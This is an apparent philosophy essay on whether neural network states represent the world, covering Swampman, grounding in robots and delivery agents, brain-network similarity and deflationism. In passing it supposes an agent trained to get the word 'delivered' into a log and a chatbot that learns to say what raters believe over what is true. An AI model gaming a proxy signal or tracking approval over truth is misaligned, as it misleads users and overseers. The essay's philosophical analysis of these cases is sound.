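Theories that explain content by function started with animals, and language models did not evolve biologically. If only evolution could supply functions, a language model would be like Swampman, with the right organisation but the wrong history. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea's theory avoids this problem. The theory allows Swampman to acquire content by learning from feedback, and they suggest that a network could do the same.

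This only makes it possible for networks to have content. Landau and Keren think current claims about what large models represent still fall short, because researchers would also have to identify the states that carry the content and explain how those states contribute to success and failure.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained chatbot. This "swamp model" would answer every question as the chatbot does, but if the comparison with Swampman holds, its states would at first represent nothing. Swampman starts learning once he leaves the swamp, whereas the swamp model would never acquire content if its weights stayed fixed. An ordinary copy of the chatbot differs because its weights come from the original's training.

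### Three systems and a bridge

Suppose researchers find a state they label "the bridge is closed" in each of three systems. The first is a language model trained only on text. The second was trained to match photographs with captions. The third is an agent that sends out vans using mapping and dispatch software, and it was rewarded in training when parcels arrived on time. The table shows whether each system's state is about the actual bridge according to each theory of reference.

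| What fixes reference | Text-only language model | Model trained on images and text | Agent trained on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Unsettled, because any intention it had would itself need to be about the bridge | Unsettled, for the same reason | Unsettled, though its planning is some reason to think it has intentions |
| Success in action | Only if answering is an action that succeeds when the answer is true | Doubtful, because a caption can match an old photograph whatever the bridge is like now | Yes, because parcels arrive on time more often when the state is right |
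| Learned function | Yes, if training preserved the state for making answers true; doubtful if the model only learned to predict text | Doubtful, if training rewarded only the matching of pictures and captions | Yes, if training preserved the state because it helped to get parcels delivered |
| An interpreter's purposes | Yes, if this helps to predict its answers | Yes, if this helps to predict which captions it chooses | Yes, and there is more behaviour to predict |
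| Causal history | Yes, through people who wrote about the bridge | Yes, through writers and photographs | Yes, through its data and its own dealings with the bridge |

The agent's practical role changes the answer under theories that appeal to success or learned function. It makes little difference under theories on which causal history fixes reference, because the text-only model already has a suitable history. It doesn't help much under theories that appeal to intention either, since we would still have to explain why the agent's plans are about that bridge.

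Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that taking in images and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A language model that passes commands to a separately built robot gains no grounding from the robot's movements if those movements had no part in shaping the model's internal states. They contrast such a model with recent robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's position and actions. Some of such a system's internal states may persist because they helped it choose movements that worked.

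The content of a network's states also depends on what its training measures and where the training takes place. If the delivery agent's reward depended on the word "delivered" appearing in a log, its states might have the function of getting that word into the log. If the agent had trained only in a simulated city, its states might at first be about simulated bridges.

It can also be unclear which part of an agent has the content. The delivery agent might write "bridge closed" in a file and read it an hour later, while no activation carries the information in between. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the language model, a planning component or the whole system, and suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways.

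### Brains as the wrong standard

None of the theories in the table refers to neurons, so it would be a mistake to deny that a network's states have content just because they are numbers in a computer. A sentence written in ink has content, although it gets that content from people. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have content of its own needs to explain what tissue contributes. If it contributes a history of selection or a role in guiding action, the question is whether a network could have that too.

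A vector doesn't represent a cup just because it resembles the brain's code for cups. Researchers who recorded single neurons in people described the neurons' responses using activations from AlexNet, so the two do resemble each other. But this shows only that they arrange pictures in similar ways. Whether AlexNet's activations are about cups depends on what training selected them for and how the network uses them.

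Landau and Keren make the same point about similarities between networks. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as networks get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared, although some local similarities remained. A close match between a large network and a brain may need a similar correction before it counts as evidence.

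### Whose success is it?

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a network's states can have content, not that the network understands anything. In a comment on their blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes and effects changes nothing in principle. His objection is about understanding, so it doesn't address their claim.

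Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, has a better objection. Engineers tune simple industrial controllers until they work well, so a controller's states also owe their existence to success. He asks how a controller differs from a neural network if a human judges the success of both. A defender of functions could accept that a controller's state represents something, such as the temperature of a tank. Chalmers says much the same about a thermostat. This view is not absurd, but it makes content rather easy to have.

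A sceptic can turn the point about human judges into a more serious argument. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers believe that the bridge is open, although it closed last week. They will reward the model for saying it is open. The model's weights change because people approve of its answers, whether or not they are true. Frogs survived because the things they caught were food, whatever those things looked like. So if the frog's state represents food, the model's state should represent what the raters believe about the bridge.

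Williams would reply that truth still helps to cause the reward, through the raters. This reply is good when the raters look up the answers, because the state of the bridge then explains what they approve of, but much weaker when they rely on what they already think. The sceptic's argument therefore leaves some chatbot states with content about the world, but probably fewer than a policy of rewarding honesty would suggest. The argument is weaker against the agent, provided that the agent's reward depends on parcels really arriving.

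### Is there anything more to find?

A deflationist like Egan would doubt that these arguments are about a further fact. According to Landau and Keren, engineers usually call any internal encoding that a model can use a "representation", and this is good enough for comparing and altering models. A deflationist can add that we choose the task. The philosopher Harding, whose approach Williams contrasts with his own, stipulates the task when she tests what a language model represents. After the move to Kraków, a traveller would count "Warsaw" as an error, while a linguist studying how people write would not, and perhaps neither is missing a fact about what the model represents.

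This is plausible about the word "error". But the traveller and the linguist can't choose what the training rewarded, which affects what the model will do. A model that learned to say what raters believe will probably go on calling the bridge open for as long as people like those raters think it is open, while one that learned to check road reports should change its answer when the reports change. Deflationists can treat "content" as a gloss on such facts and still prefer the gloss that better predicts the model's behaviour.

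But they would have to give up some larger claims. If "representation" means only a useful encoding, the similarity between large models can't show that the models are all coming to represent reality as it is. Landau and Keren think that anyone who claims this must first explain what gives the encodings their content.

### If the states do have content

If some of a network's states are about the world, the network can be wrong about the world, not just unhelpful to its users. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people could also misinterpret a model's output if they read it in a way that didn't fit what the model represented, much as people misinterpret each other.

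The content might not match any human concept. The delivery agent's state might respond to closed bridges, parades and heavy traffic after football matches, because all of these make parcels late. Researchers who had tested it only on closures would label it "the bridge is closed", and would then wrongly conclude that a bridge was closed when the state was responding to match traffic. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because networks learn under pressures very different from ours, even when they learn from human text.

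It doesn't follow that the network understands bridges, has beliefs about them or is conscious of anything. Blindsight shows that a state can represent something without anyone being conscious of it. The agent's state could likewise represent the closed bridge and send the vans through the tunnel without any experience of a bridge.
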